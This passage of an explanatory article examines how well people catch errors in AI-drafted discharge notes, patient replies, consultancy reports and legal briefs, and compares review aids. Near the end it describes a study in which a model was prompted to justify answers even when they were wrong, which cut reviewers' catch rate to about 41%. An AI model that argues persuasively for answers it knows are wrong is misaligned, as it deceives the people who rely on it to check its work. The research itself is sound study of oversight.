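| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 82% | 4 |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 27% | 16 |

Both rates are imprecise because the counts are small. The 95% confidence intervals are about 61% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for abbreviations. They don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the calculation treats each error as independent, and one hurried clinician could account for several.

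### Why a wrong expansion looks right

In an invented example, a doctor examines a vomiting child and types "BS normal", meaning bowel sounds, but the model writes "breath sounds were normal". A clinician who glances from the draft to the chart may miss the error, because the initials match, the entry is in the right place, and a doctor would have checked breath sounds. To notice it, the clinician has to remember or work out what "BS" meant in this examination.

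If the model adds that staff showed the family how to use an inhaler, the clinician who treated the child will probably remember that nobody mentioned inhalers. A reviewer who had never met the family could still catch the addition by searching the chart, which has no record of it.

This is the most likely explanation for the gap, but the trial's figures don't test it. Clinicians may also have noticed some wrong expansions and left them because they seemed trivial. Either way, a reviewer who checks only that the source contains a matching entry will approve the error, just as they would approve a genuine quotation that the model has misread.

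Expanding an abbreviation also hides its ambiguity from later readers. A GP who reads "breath sounds" in a letter has no reason to suspect that the original was "BS", which could mean several things. Hospitals could easily reduce the problem by printing the original abbreviation beside each expansion, or by letting the model expand only abbreviations with a single agreed meaning.

### Why the number of edits says little

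Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%), but they made only 24 corrections of the two kinds that the researchers counted. Those corrections can explain edits to at most 24 drafts, so in at least half of the edited drafts the clinician corrected neither kind of error. The other edits may have fixed different mistakes, added details or adjusted the wording, so the edit rate alone doesn't show that the clinicians checked the drafts carefully.

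The edit rate, which is the share of drafts that clinicians change, doesn't measure the share of errors they catch. If clinicians reworded the opening line of every draft and checked nothing else, they would edit 100% of the drafts and catch none of the errors. If a better model made mistakes in only 3 of 58 drafts, clinicians who corrected those and changed nothing else would catch every error with an edit rate of about 5%. A falling edit rate could therefore mean that the model has improved or that clinicians have stopped reading the drafts.

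The distinction matters because hospital software records edits most easily. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, and reports that such studies commonly measured message length and edit distance, the amount of text a clinician changed. In live pilots, clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts before sending them. This is useful evidence about the drafts, but it doesn't measure what share of the errors clinicians caught.

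Yesil recommends that hospitals compare the model's unedited output with the final record. A program can list what the clinician changed, but it can't pick out the errors the clinician missed, because they look the same as correct sentences left unchanged. Someone has to check the unedited draft against the chart, preferably without knowing what the clinician changed, and then look up each error in the signed version to see whether it was corrected. A hospital could do this for a random sample of drafts each month.

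### What happened to the families

The trial mainly tested whether families understood the discharge information, judged by whether their account at follow-up agreed with the record. The difference between the groups was −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). The model's drafts made no detectable difference, though the interval is compatible with a modest benefit or harm.

The researchers also looked for discrepancies in the final records meant for doctors, and rated none as seriously consequential across the 117 cases. This is reassuring, since 20 of the errors they had counted remained after review. Most wrong expansions are probably like the invented one about breath sounds, which is false but wouldn't change the child's treatment.

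However, finding no serious errors in a sample of 58 documents is still compatible with a rate of about 5%, which would be about 500 documents a year in a department that discharges 10,000 children. The trial took place in a single hospital and didn't follow the children's health after discharge.

### Four faulty replies in a simulated inbox

Replies to patients give a doctor more to check than a discharge document does, because the model has to interpret symptoms as well as repeat a record. Biro and colleagues simulated this kind of review in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. At least 13 of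 the doctors missed each one, the average doctor missed about two-thirds of them, and only one doctor dealt with all four.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors. They fall into types that a doctor would have to find in different ways.

| Error in the draft | Type | What the doctor needed in order to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medicine | Contradiction, if the name no longer matches the patient's record | The patient's list of medicines |
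| Old guidance on COVID-19 vaccination | Outdated knowledge | The current guidance |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Omission | Knowledge of what those symptoms can mean |
| A reply about stomach viruses when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis | Omission, and a conclusion that doesn't follow | Another explanation for the child's symptoms |

A doctor could check the draft against the patient's entire record and still miss the vaccination error, because nothing in the record shows that national advice has changed. The doctor has to know the new guidance or look it up. In the blood clot case, the evidence is in the patient's message, but nothing in the draft indicates that it is important.

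Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that needs emergency treatment. Its early symptoms, such as vomiting and stomach pain, also fit a stomach virus, so the draft's interpretation was plausible to a reader who didn't look for a better one. Only 5 of the 20 doctors flagged it. A doctor who reads a draft right after the parent's message is more likely to check whether the reply sounds reasonable, when they might otherwise have asked what could be causing the symptoms.

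The study had one or two examples of each type of error, so it can't show which type doctors miss most. It also had no group of doctors replying without drafts. Some doctors would probably have overlooked the child's condition even without a draft, and the study can't distinguish them from doctors the draft misled.

Some doctors edited a faulty draft without correcting its error. Of the 20 doctors, seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited, but at least 13 missed each error, so at least four edited each draft and left the error in. For the child with ketoacidosis, 15 doctors missed the problem and at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least six edited the reply but kept the advice about a stomach virus.

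More than a fifth of these drafts were faulty. Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, so doctors reviewing a better model's drafts might catch a smaller share. But doctors in a real clinic might catch more, because they often know the patient and would be answering someone who could come to harm.

In the survey afterwards, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% said they were trustworthy and 75% thought they were safe to use, even though the same doctors had just missed most of the errors. A hospital that surveyed its doctors this way would learn whether they wanted to keep the tool, but not whether they were catching its errors.

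### Doctors preferred the model's summaries

The case for model-written drafts starts with the fact that doctors' own documents are often poor. Imperial College London describes a study of discharge summaries for 1,294 real hospital stays. Clinicians had written about half of the summaries at the time, and GPT-4o mini, now an old model, generated the rest from the patient records. Twelve doctors who routinely write such summaries judged them without knowing which were which. They approved 92% of the model's summaries with minor changes at most, compared with 70% of the clinicians'.

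The model's summaries also looked safer. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 26.2% of them scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect clinical information, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries. For the section on plans and requested actions, the figures were 26.8% for the model and 51.5% for the clinicians.

These results are consistent with the low catch rates in the other two studies, because the number of errors that reach the patient depends on how many the draft starts with as well as how many the doctor removes. If a draft starts with D errors and the doctor catches a share c, then D × (1 − c) remain. At the 27% catch rate for abbreviations, a draft could start with 37% more errors than a doctor's own note and still be no worse after review (1 ÷ 0.73 = 1.37). At 82%, it could start with more than five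 times as many. If the draft starts with fewer errors than the doctor's own note, as the Imperial ratings suggest, even weak review leaves the patient better off, provided that the errors are equally serious and editing adds no new ones.

How well a model's draft compares with a doctor's depends partly on the doctor. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a blinded comparison of 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch university hospital in April 2025. The reviewers found the model's summaries shorter and about as correct, but less complete. Both reviewers trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. The Dutch doctors seem to have set a higher standard than the London ones, although the tools and rating questions also differed.

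### What "approved" can include

The Imperial doctors rated raw drafts, and no one planted or counted errors for them to find. Their approval shows that they preferred the drafts to the clinicians' summaries, and the harm scores suggest how much they would still have had to correct.

Reviewers rejected only 8% of the model's summaries, but 26.2% of the summaries scored 3 or higher for potential harm, so at least 18% had both approval and a score in that range. The same is true of at least 15% of the clinicians' summaries. The reviewers weren't necessarily careless, since "minor changes" could include the one that removes the danger, such as correcting a wrong dose. But the 92% approval rate includes both summaries that are ready to send and summaries that could hurt someone if a busy doctor skipped the minor change.

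*Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026), an earlier and much smaller Imperial study, asked doctors about each summary, "would you be willing to sign your name to it?" In the final test of nine summaries, three got "yes", five got "yes, with minor changes" and one got "no". The study reports this as 89% positive, counting "yes, with minor changes" as positive, but the doctors would have signed only three summaries as they stood. Two of the nine clinical summaries were inaccurate, so at least one of them was rated positively.

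Raters can also miss errors for the same reasons as reviewers. A rater who reads "breath sounds were normal" and finds "BS normal" in the chart will score the sentence as correct, even if "BS" meant something else. Relying on users' feedback makes this worse. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* describes a hospital tool that gave doctors a new draft every day, which they could edit or ignore. Their feedback mentioned omissions and inaccuracies but few invented statements. The doctors could only report errors they noticed, so their feedback gives a minimum number of errors and can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

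### When editing lowers the score

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens after a doctor edits a draft, which the Imperial study did not. At a large hospital in Seoul, six emergency doctors each wrote discharge notes by hand for the same 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they edited drafts for those cases from a small model that the researchers had trained on the hospital's notes. Three other emergency doctors then rated all the versions without knowing which was which.

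| Average score out of 5 | Manual note | Model's draft | Draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited notes beat the manual ones on every measure. But compared with the unedited drafts, they were shorter, no more useful, and slightly less complete and correct. The doctors seem to have cut material to suit their own style, including some that the raters valued. When patients had seen a specialist, the raters found the unedited drafts more useful than the edited notes.

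The differences in completeness and correctness are about a tenth of a point, and the raters agreed only weakly about correctness. When Song and colleagues used only each rater's first look at each case, the two differences were no longer significant. These results therefore don't show that the doctors should have left the drafts alone.

Average scores also barely reflect rare errors. The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found one fabrication, a statement that staff had applied a splint and a dressing when they hadn't. It may have been the most important error in the set. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. The doctors' average score for correctness still went down. Even if the fabrication had cut that draft's correctness from 5 to 1, fixing it would have raised the average across 50 drafts by only 0.08.

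That catch rate of five out of six comes from a single error, but it is close to the 82% for unsupported additions in the children's trial. The audit also found omissions in six drafts, but it gives no catch rate for omissions because it checked for the missing items in the manual notes, not the edited ones. The doctors had left out the same items in 21 of the 36 corresponding manual notes. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the items weren't very important. It may also mean that doctors in a hurry overlook the same things as the model, and so are unlikely to notice when a draft omits them.

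### How long correction takes

The Korean doctors took a median of 69.5 seconds to write a note and 32 seconds to edit a draft. They had written up the same cases an hour earlier, so familiarity may explain some of the time saved. At 250 words a minute, a doctor can read about 130 words in 32 seconds, so one who didn't already remember the case would have little time to compare the draft with the record.

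Drafts of replies to patients seem to save less time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians in a New York University study saved about 20 seconds per reply. If that is 7% of the total, a reply took nearly five minutes without a draft. The scoping review found inconsistent time savings across studies, even though many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their workload. Even with a draft, the doctor often has to decide what the patient's symptoms mean before replying, whereas a discharge note mostly restates a record.

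*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, a Dartmouth College study that Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues presented in July 2026, estimates how much rewriting such drafts need. The researchers compared model drafts with clinicians' replies, sentence by sentence. They counted content found only in the clinician's reply as an addition and content found only in the draft as a deletion, then combined the two into an F1 score. The best models scored 0.25 and 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a reduction of about a quarter in the editing a clinician would otherwise do.

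When the researchers used one clinician's message as the draft for a colleague's, it scored 0.24, no better than a model's draft. Unless clinicians are wrong as often as models, most of the estimated editing therefore reflects the many acceptable ways to answer a patient rather than error correction. A doctor who rewrites three-quarters of a sound draft to suit their own preferences may have less attention left for the sentence that is wrong.

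Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies, but small models without special instructions did so in only 2%. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. They were interpreting the patient's symptoms when a clinician would usually have asked for more information. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who had constant nausea. The draft said that the medicine might require some changes to her diet. The physician deleted that and asked whether she could be pregnant.

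According to Dartmouth's announcement, editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply, but the researchers didn't time anyone and plan to do so in later work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit once doctors have to change less than 30% of the text. He reports that colleagues save about 25% of their time on short messages. The test of the leading commercial models used 100 partly synthetic messages. Those models are about a year old, so current ones may need less editing.

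*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues, which found that messages about clinical interpretations took physicians the most time each. Corrections to scheduling details took the most time in total because they were so frequent. A clinic could save time by fixing the scheduling errors with software. Its doctors would then spend a larger share of their reviewing time on the interpretations, which need their judgment.

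### Errors per sentence and errors per document

How rare errors seem depends on whether they are counted by document or by sentence. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Kornblith and colleagues (2025) found that of 100 summaries GPT-4 wrote from emergency records, 42% contained invented information and 47% left out something relevant. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences. Most of the researchers on this second study work for Tortus AI, a London company.

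A low error rate per sentence can mean a high rate per document. If one sentence in 100 contains an invented statement and a note has 40 sentences, then 33% of notes contain at least one (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Similarly, if GPT-4's summaries had 20 sentences each, the 42% would correspond to fewer than 3 bad sentences in every 100. Both calculations assume that errors occur independently, but real errors probably cluster in difficult cases.

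A patient or GP reads whole documents, so the error rate per document is the better guide to risk. If a doctor takes 10 seconds to check each sentence against the record, a 40-sentence note takes almost seven minutes, which few emergency doctors could spend on every patient. If one sentence in 100 has an error, the doctor would spend about 17 minutes checking for each error found, even if they caught every error.

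Doctors can catch more errors by choosing where to look. Kornblith and colleagues found that inaccuracies and inventions were most common in the plan sections of the summaries, while omissions were concentrated in the physical examination and the history of the complaint. The average error had little potential for harm, at 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and only three errors could have caused permanent harm or worse. A doctor with one minute should probably check the plan first, because it tells patients and other doctors what to do next. To catch omissions in the examination and history, the doctor can recall the most important findings before reading the draft and then look for each of them.

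## Published reports and court filings with invented sources

Consultants' reports and legal briefs are harder to check than a draft medical note, which a doctor can compare with the patient's chart. Their sources are scattered across books, press releases and court judgments, and the reader has only footnotes to go by. Outsiders who followed such footnotes have found sources that don't exist, in documents that several professionals had read before publication. They have also found real sources that don't support the claims attached to them. A reader can miss these errors of interpretation even after looking up the source.

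### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

In December 2024 the Australian government hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, whose IT system automates penalties for people on welfare, such as pausing their payments. Deloitte had to check the system's code against legislation and policy. Its 237-page final report, dated 4 July 2025, cost A$440,000, according to ETSII UPM's *When AI «hallucinates»* (2025).

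On 22 August a journalist sent the government a list of suspect references. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released the list along with other letters. Press coverage reported the invented quotation in the last row.

| Source in Deloitte's report | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| A 2021 book by Lisa Burton Crawford on justice in the welfare state, cited on five pages | The book doesn't exist. |
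| A second 2021 book by Burton Crawford, on administrative discretion | The book doesn't exist. |
| A 2012 article by Carolyn Adams on the social security system | The article doesn't appear to exist. |
| A 2024 article by Terry Carney on automation and welfare | The article exists, but the title was wrong and the journalist wrote that it argued for something else. |
| A quotation from a Federal Court judgment | The quotation was made up. |

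Deloitte had cited Carney for a point about building software in separate modules, but the journalist described the article as arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. Such an article would be poor support for Deloitte's point, even if it didn't contradict it. In its letters, Deloitte treated this as a citation error like the others and didn't discuss whether the article supported the claim.

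Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors and alerted the media. Accounting Times reports that he had come across more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues. This suggests that he first relied on his knowledge of the field, since a specialist is likely to doubt a colleague's book that he has never heard of. Confirming the errors required checking the sources. Burton Crawford confirmed that neither book existed, and somebody had evidently opened Carney's article, because the journalist's list includes its real title and a page number. A reader who knew nothing about welfare law could have found the same errors by looking up every reference, but would have had less reason to check.

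Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) released. After finishing the review, the team used generative AI for two "publishing related tasks". They gave the AI a summary of a court case brought by Deanna Amato and asked for a shorter one. They also gave it draft citations and a list of sources, and asked it to complete the citations in the right style. Staff had been trained to check all output against source materials. A pre-publication check corrected some errors but missed others.

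The invented quotation was probably in the Amato summary, since Deloitte later corrected errors there. If so, comparing the short summary with the longer one might have exposed it. Calling these tasks "publishing related" makes them sound clerical, which may be why the check was too light. But a tool that completes a citation has to supply facts such as a title and a year, and one that shortens a summary has to select what matters in the case.

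Deloitte sent a corrected report on 26 September, and the government put it online in early October. A notice on the department's web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) mentions "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of the newspaper coverage, says the corrected version omits more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and has a rewritten reference list.

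The corrected version also disclosed that an AI tool had helped to analyse the system's code. The department had approved that use in advance, and Deloitte didn't blame it for the false references. In its letter listing the changes, Deloitte didn't mention adding anything about the AI tools that had shortened the case summary and completed the citations, so the corrected report apparently didn't disclose their use.

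The department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price, and Fortune (2025) reported that the firm would give a partial refund. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, the deputy secretary responsible, replied that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never mentioned AI as the cause.

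### KPMG's 45 citations

In October 2025 KPMG, another of the largest accounting and consulting firms, published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* (June 2026) checked all 45 citations in the report. GPTZero sells a tool for finding false citations, so it benefits from finding many. But it published its verdict on each citation, along with the real source it thought was the most likely match.

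GPTZero judged five of KPMG's citations accurate. Another 28 had an altered title, author or date, but GPTZero could still identify the source, and 12 were too vague to trace. In a separate table, it judged whether each source supported KPMG's claim. Combining the two tables shows little relation between a citation's accuracy and whether its source supported the claim.

| Citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it | Not assessed |
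|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Flawed, but source identified (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Too vague to trace (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

A reviewer who kept only the claims with accurate citations would keep two unsupported claims and throw out eleven supported ones. Some of the verdicts are debatable. GPTZero marked one source down mainly for its poor quality, and one of the two unsupported claims may only have had its footnote in the wrong place. Changing a few verdicts would not remove the mismatch.

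Several of the errors are misreadings of real pages. KPMG cited a Microsoft article about the telecoms company KPN as evidence of AI agents, but the "agents" in the article are people. A reviewer who searched the page for "agents" would have found the word and might have accepted the citation. KPMG also cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI to support claims that a Japanese railway used AI agents. It credited the Austrian energy company Verbund with technology from a start-up that Verbund had invested in, and added household features that the source doesn't mention.

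According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, the Financial Times verified the errors, and UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what KPMG had written about them. KPMG removed the report from its websites and began investigating how it came to be published, according to ThreatCluster's *KPMG Withdraws AI Report Amid Hallucination Claims* (2026). GPTZero suspects, based on the pattern of errors, that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of AI agents and that nobody at KPMG checked the results.

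### Invented cases and misused ones

Courts provide a longer record, because judges often explain in writing what was wrong with a filing. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

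The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. The types of error may be changing too. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation in February that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law. Courts and opponents are less likely to notice these than a case that doesn't exist, so the count could have fallen partly because nobody caught some of the errors.

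In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin labels the errors in each decision as fabricated, falsely quoted or misrepresented. He doesn't publish a total for each label, but individual entries do include counts. Social Science Space analysed the entries up to mid-December 2025 and found that fabricated citations were the most common type of error and that misrepresented precedents were also frequent. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that brought fake citations to wide attention, lists 10 fabricated cases, 7 misrepresented ones and 1 false quotation. The entry for *Matter of Matos*, a New York decision from November 2025, lists three errors, all misrepresentations of case law, for which the court publicly censured the lawyer.

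Even a complete count would probably understate how often filings misrepresent real cases, because misrepresentation is harder to detect than an invented citation. Anyone can check whether a case exists by typing its citation into a free database, but Hicks says that checking whether it supports the point takes "a careful read of the cited case." Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* adds that a skim may even reassure the reader, because the case often concerns a related area of law.

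### What the signing lawyer had to check

In a Delaware dispute in January 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief they had revised with an AI tool. Five days later, their opponents pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements.

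One claim in the brief was that Delaware courts recognise that people managing others' interests "almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve". The brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real case about the use of company money for personal benefit, but the case contains no such principle. The signing lawyer nevertheless told the court that the authorities were real and supported the arguments.

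In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) ordered the lawyer and his firm to explain why she shouldn't penalise them. Under the court's rules, anyone who signs a filing certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal contentions "are warranted by existing law". Citing cases that exist isn't enough. Will wrote that the signing lawyer can't meet this duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". She asked whether lawyers had verified the cited text, and whether the signer had personally reviewed the judicial opinions before filing the correction.

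The court eventually ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). Brinsa (2026) notes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee.

### How the errors passed several readers

The usual explanation for why invented sources get through review is that each reader assumes someone else has looked up the sources, the text reads well, and internal reviewers concentrate on argument and style. The evidence for the first reason is much better than for the other two.

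Brinsa reports that the signing lawyer in the Delaware dispute had left citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal. In a separate federal case, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief. One of them said he had received the brief at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* reports that a lawyer for the insurer State Farm believed her AI platform checked citations itself, and that false authorities ended up in eight filings.

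Divided responsibility is mostly an inference for the consulting reports. Deloitte has confirmed that a review missed errors, but hasn't said who did the review or whether they opened the sources. Rishniw wrote that her department had expected "the highest level of quality assurance" from Deloitte, which suggests that officials relied on the firm to check its own references.

Fluent writing may have made readers less suspicious, since a plausible title credited to a real scholar gives them little reason to check it. This is also an inference, because none of these investigations tested what the reviewers noticed.

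One case counts against the idea that internal reviewers were focused on the argument. EY Canada, part of another large accounting firm, recalled a report in May 2026 after an investigation found problems with up to 60% of its references. AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* (2026) describes a contradiction in the same report. The summary put the world market for loyalty points at over US$200 billion, with 30% to 50% of the points unused, but later pages put the unused points alone at over US$200 billion. A reader following the argument could have caught this without opening any sources. Perhaps different people read different parts, or nobody read the report closely.

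Adding readers helps little if none of them is assigned to open the sources. If three people each open a random tenth of the references, the chance that all three skip a particular one is about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). One person who spent five minutes on each of KPMG's 45 citations would finish in under four hours and should find every one whose source can't be found. Checking whether the sources support the claims would take longer, and that person would need to record the supporting passages so that others could see what had been checked.

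### Do the conclusions survive?

Deloitte told the department that its corrections "do not impact, affect or change the findings and recommendations". In PQ Magazine's *AI errors 'star' in Deloitte report*, Rudge argues that nobody can trust recommendations based on a flawed, originally undisclosed and non-expert method. He objects partly to the use of AI in the core analysis, so correcting the footnotes would not fully answer him. In its letters, Deloitte describes AI as supporting the analysis of the code, but that description doesn't show how much of the work people checked.

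Deloitte's defence is plausible for findings about the code, as far as the false references are concerned. Whether a program applies penalties as the law requires depends on the program and the law, and the false references don't affect either. The defence is weaker for any claim about justice or legal principle that relied on Burton Crawford's supposed book, because such a claim is justified only if the report gives other good reasons for it.

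It also matters when the false source entered the work. Deloitte says its team used the citation tools after completing the review. If so, the invented books can't have shaped the findings. If GPTZero is right about KPMG, the false material came first because the AI tool supplied the case studies themselves, and deleting the footnotes would leave the errors in the text.

Deloitte's defence implies that the original report looked better supported than it was. If a report can lose a dozen sources without any effect on its findings, those sources added little. A garbled reference to a real source is an exception. Deloitte had given the tool a list of sources, so some of the false citations may have replaced genuine ones. Correcting those citations would restore the missing support, provided someone reads the sources and confirms that they back the claims.

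Courts have been strict about deletions. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, one side removed fake cases from a filing but kept the legal claims that relied on them. The court refused to accept this as a correction and called it a coverup, according to Vaquill AI (2026). A legal argument needs authority in a way that a finding about computer code does not, but a consultant who deletes a footnote should still ask whether the sentence would convince a reader who had never seen the footnote.

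How much sound evidence a report needs depends on the claim. "Some companies use AI agents with customers" needs only one sound example. If the only source for a claim about a particular bank or railway doesn't support it, the claim fails. "Companies around the world are adopting AI agents" needs a broad set of examples, but GPTZero found full support for only 12 of the 33 case-study citations it could assess. KPMG's report also summarised an annual study of customers' experiences, and those results could be sound even if every case study were wrong.

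Outsiders can't easily check Deloitte's assurance. The firm reviewed its own report, under the direction of its chief risk officer. It then sent the department marked-up copies showing the revisions, in an email headed "Not for distribution". A reader who wants to know which claims had their sources removed has to find the July version and compare it with the revised one.

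## Checking answers against documents with passages or model explanations

A reviewer who opens every source, as someone should have done with KPMG's 45 citations, spends much of the time searching for the right page. To shorten the search, many AI tools show a few passages from the document beside each answer, or a model's explanation arguing that the answer is right. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study from Australia's national science agency, compared both aids with access to the whole document.

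### Fifteen answers, some of them wrong

The researchers recruited 162 people in the United States through a paid online study site and randomly assigned them to three groups of 54. Each person checked five answers about each of three news articles on saving threatened animals. The answers gave the location of the study, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. Participants marked each answer correct or incorrect and rated how sure they were.

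A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, had produced the 15 answers, and all were right. To obtain errors, the researchers asked the model for plausible but wrong answers and edited them to match the original ones in form and detail. One article described a Scottish project that fed predators to keep them from raiding the nests of the capercaillie, a large grouse. For this article, the wrong location was Alberta, Canada, and the wrong technology was drones with thermal cameras instead of camera traps. On average, 30% of the answers people saw were wrong.

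The first group could open the full article and search it. The second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and the third saw an explanation by gpt-oss-20b. The second and third groups could not open the article.

### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

| | Whole article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
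| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Catch rate (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| False alarm rate (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, and the three groups were about equally sure of their judgments. But only 70% of the answers were right, so people who accepted 86.5% of them must have accepted many wrong ones. When Irons and colleagues looked at the wrong answers alone, people with explanations did significantly worse than either other group.

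The catch rates in the table follow from the published averages. If a is the share of correct answers that people accept and c is the catch rate, then:

accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3c

acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − c)

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives:

c = ½ × (1 + (accuracy − acceptance) ÷ 0.3)

For the explanation group, (0.808 − 0.865) ÷ 0.3 is −0.19, so c is about 0.41. The calculation assumes that exactly 30% of each group's answers were wrong, so the rates are approximate. The gap was hard to see in overall accuracy because people with explanations almost never rejected a correct answer, which made up for most of the errors they missed.

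That trade would look even better if errors were rarer, but this would be misleading. If the same rates held for the earlier report of 300 claims, 15 of them wrong, reviewers with explanations would catch 6 of the errors and flag 5 or 6 sound claims. They would be right about 95% of the claims, but so would someone who accepted every claim without reading it. Reviewers with passages would catch 12 errors and flag about 45 sound claims, for an accuracy of 84%. A team that chose between the aids by accuracy would therefore choose explanations, even though reviewers using them would miss nine errors and reviewers using passages would miss three.

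Because of the false alarms, someone would have to look up those 57 flagged claims in the full document, which would take about 44 minutes at 46 seconds each. The passages would then save only about 20 minutes compared with using the whole article for every claim. They should save more with documents longer than a news article.

### Why explanations hid the errors

Passages shorten the search, but the reader still has to compare them with the answer and decide whether it is right. An explanation also gives the reader a decision, and agreeing with it is the quickest way to finish. Irons and colleagues relate this to research on automation, which finds that machines that gather information tend to help people, but that people notice fewer errors when machines also recommend a decision. Skitka's students showed this automation bias in the flight simulator.

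People who saw explanations didn't trust them any more than the other groups trusted the passages or the article. But they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the article group and 4.3 in the passage group. Perhaps people who accepted most of the answers concluded that the AI must be accurate, and then checked less. People who trusted the AI more accepted more answers (a correlation of 0.57), but that doesn't show which came first.

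Explanations reduced accuracy mainly on the longer answers. For the threats, the main finding and the recommended actions, people with explanations were significantly less accurate than people with the whole article, and they accepted far more answers. For the location and the technology, the type of aid made no significant difference to accuracy. Agreeing with the explanation saves more work on a longer answer, because checking a list of three threats means confirming each one, while checking a location only means looking for one place name.

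People with passages had the opposite problem with long answers, accepting fewer of them than people with the article did. The three paragraphs they were given may not have contained all the support for a long answer, and they seem to have rejected what they couldn't confirm. These results come from only nine long answers and six short ones, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

The design of the explanations probably made them more misleading. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they prompted the model to justify the answer even when it was wrong. Its output sometimes contradicted the answer anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. The 41% catch rate therefore applies to explanations meant to defend the answer. A model prompted to assess whether the answer was correct might mislead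 fewer people.

### How word matching chooses passages

The passages came from BM25, a long-established search formula that scores each paragraph by the words it shares with a query. In this study the query was the model's answer together with the name of the field. For each shared word, BM25 multiplies the word's rarity by a measure of how often the paragraph uses it. In a common version:

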